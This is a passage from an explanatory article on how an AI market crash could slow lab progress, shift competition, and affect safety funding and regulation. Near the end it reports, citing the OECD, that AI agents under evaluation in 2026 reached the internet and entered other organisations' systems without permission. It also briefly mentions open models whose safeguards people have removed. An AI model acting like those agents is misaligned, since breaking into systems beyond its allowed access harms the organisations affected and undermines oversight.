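
The effect on progress also depends on how much labs can improve their methods. Suppose the next big advance needs ten times as much computing as the last. If a crash slows the growth of a lab's research computing from fourfold to twofold a year, the lab gets there in 40 months instead of 20. If better methods also triple what the lab gets from each chip every year, it gets there in about 15 months instead of 11, so the crash delays the advance by about four months rather than 20.

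People disagree about which case is closer to the truth. Diehl expects scarcity to produce better methods. But researchers usually have to test a new method at some scale before they trust it, so a lab with fewer chips may find fewer improvements. And a lab can study a rival's cheaper model only if somebody has paid to develop it.

A reset would slow some labs more than others. Google can pay for research out of advertising profits, while OpenAI depends on investors. If most labs had to slow down together, each would be less likely to lose customers by pausing, but the few that could afford to continue would pull ahead.

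### What a crash would mean for AI safety

Some people who worry about the dangers of AI see an opportunity in a crash. AI companies would have less money for lobbying, and politicians would be less afraid of spoiling a boom. Governments could use the lull to require companies to say what a new model is for and have independent auditors check its safety tests before release. If the next big advance took 40 months instead of 20, researchers would also have twice as long to work out how to control it.

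They would need money to use that time. Safety research brings in little revenue, so a lab short of cash may cut it before it cuts its sales staff. It may also test models less before release because it needs the income. Outside groups that rely on donors with shares in AI companies would also risk losing funding. Gifts from Anthropic's employees, which the company matches, would probably shrink along with its share price.

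Politicians might not use the lull the way safety advocates hope. After a crash, many would conclude that AI had been overrated and turn to other problems. In a recession, they might even loosen the rules to get companies building again.

If only three or four rich companies could still train leading models, regulators would have fewer to supervise, and each company might feel less pressure to rush. But those companies would be harder to challenge, and governments would depend on them for expertise. Gurley warned that heavy regulation could leave the market to a few large companies, and a crash could have the same effect.

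Existing models would stay dangerous whatever happened to share prices. The OECD notes that in 2026, AI agents under evaluation got onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. It estimates that a severe AI failure in the United States could cost between $11 billion and $85 billion. Cheap surplus chips would make it easier for anyone to run an open model, including people who had removed its safeguards. If a lab went bankrupt, its models would be among its most valuable assets, and its creditors would want to sell them to the highest bidder, who might not keep the staff who knew how the models could go wrong.
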